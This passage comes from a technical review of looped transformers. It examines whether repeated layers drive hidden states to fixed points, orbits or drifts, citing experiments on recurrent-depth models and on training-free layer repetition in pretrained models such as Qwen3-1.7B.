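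Because the block receives $e$ at every repetition, the state can converge to a different point for each prompt. In the one-dimensional map $s_i=0.8\,s_{i-1}+e$, with $e$ fixed, the difference between any two starting states shrinks by a fifth per step, and the state approaches $5e$. Two prompts with $e=1$ and $e=2$ that both start at 0 therefore approach 5 and 10, moving apart even though the map contracts for each of them. If the block received the prompt only at the start, the map would be $s_i=0.8\,s_{i-1}$, and every prompt would converge to 0. ALBERT is closer to this second case, which may be one reason its tokens collapse when it runs for too long.

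Geiping and colleagues tested whether states converge by measuring the raw distance between each token's state and its state after 128 repetitions. The block normalises its output, so norm growth can't distort these distances much. Many tokens approached their final state, at rates that depended on the context. In one question about wrongdoing, the key word's state converged most slowly.

Other tokens did not settle. In plots of the six directions with the most variation, the token "3" in an arithmetic question moved in an orbit, and the token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction. An orbit can still be an attractor if nearby states approach it, but a steady drift is hard to reconcile with an attractor.

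Measuring distance from the 128th state weakens the evidence for convergence, because that distance is zero at step 128 by construction. A token that drifted in a straight line at constant speed would also appear to approach a limit. The size of each step, $|s_{i+1}-s_i|$, would distinguish convergence from drift, because it goes to zero only if the state stops moving.

Runs from different starting points provide better evidence. When Geiping and colleagues began from different random states, the same fixed points, orbits or drifts appeared. This tests recovery from a very large displacement, because the whole starting state is replaced. Starting from the previous token's final state instead of noise reduced the average number of repetitions needed by only one or two, which also suggests that the starting state's influence fades quickly. However, Geiping and colleagues illustrated the fixed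 points, orbits and drifts with a few examples and did not report how many tokens follow each pattern.

Training also encourages this behaviour. Each training example used a new random starting state and a random number of repetitions, so the loss favoured predictions that depended on neither. Training an ordinary transformer doesn't encourage this independence, because the model always starts from the token's embedding and runs the same number of layers.

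Repeating layers does not by itself keep hidden states stable. *Parcae* (2026) describes looped models whose residual stream can explode, and prevents this by limiting the largest singular value of the parameters that inject the prompt. In the resulting model, the benefit of extra repetitions at test time levels off exponentially. This would happen if the states approached a fixed point, but also if they kept changing in ways that don't affect the output.

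### Running ordinary layers more than once

Repeating some of an ordinary model's layers without retraining also turns it into a looped model. If a hidden state had reached a fixed point of those layers, repeating them would not change it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, repeated groups of middle layers in several families of pretrained models and found that plain repetition almost always lowered accuracy. In a tiny network with two-dimensional states, error grew because the states drifted farther outward with each repetition. The average squared error was 0.015 without repetition, 2.88 with two passes and 335 with eight.

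They got better results by taking smaller steps. If $g$ is the map from the state before the group of layers to the state after it, each of $K$ passes makes only part of the usual move:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\frac1K\big(g(x_k)-x_k\big).$$

Taking two such half-steps through four middle layers raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score over 16 tasks by 0.55 points. Using six layers lowered the score by 0.82 points, and using all 28 lowered it by 27.73, from 55.54 to 27.81.

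The smaller steps can succeed without an attractor. Suppose the layers add the same nonzero vector $v$ to every state. Two half-steps give $x+v$, the model's usual output, while two plain passes give $x+2v$. Only plain repetition would then disturb the layers that follow, even though the repeated layers have no fixed point and contract nothing. Half-steps work well when the update changes little along the way.

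Chen and colleagues repeated blocks of middle layers and measured accuracy, not distances between states. Their results therefore don't rule out a late layer that shrinks small differences between states while moving the whole state somewhere new. But they make it unlikely that middle layers bring states to a fixed point. They also show why adding steps can't establish whether an ordinary model contracts its states, because the later layers were trained on states that had taken the usual number of steps.

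### What carries over to ordinary transformers

Attention's tendency to give tokens a shared component also applies to language models, at least as a baseline. Koubbi and colleagues showed that it requires neither repeated weights nor training. The guarantee of a single final cluster does not apply, because it depends on $V$ and on far more depth than a language model has.

An ordinary transformer receives the prompt only once, but its last token can attend to the earlier tokens at every attention block, which partly serves the same purpose as injecting the prompt into a looped block. Its layers could therefore shrink a disturbance to the last token's state without losing the prompt, as a looped block does. If they shrank differences in all the tokens' states at once, the prompt's information would be lost because no token would still hold it.

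An ordinary model runs each of its layers only once, so the fixed points and basins of looped models do not apply to it. Experimenters can still use the looped-model method of comparing many starting states under the same prompt. They could replace the last token's state at the first late layer with many different states, then measure the raw distances among them after each further layer. This would show whether those layers bring the states together, even without a fixed point.
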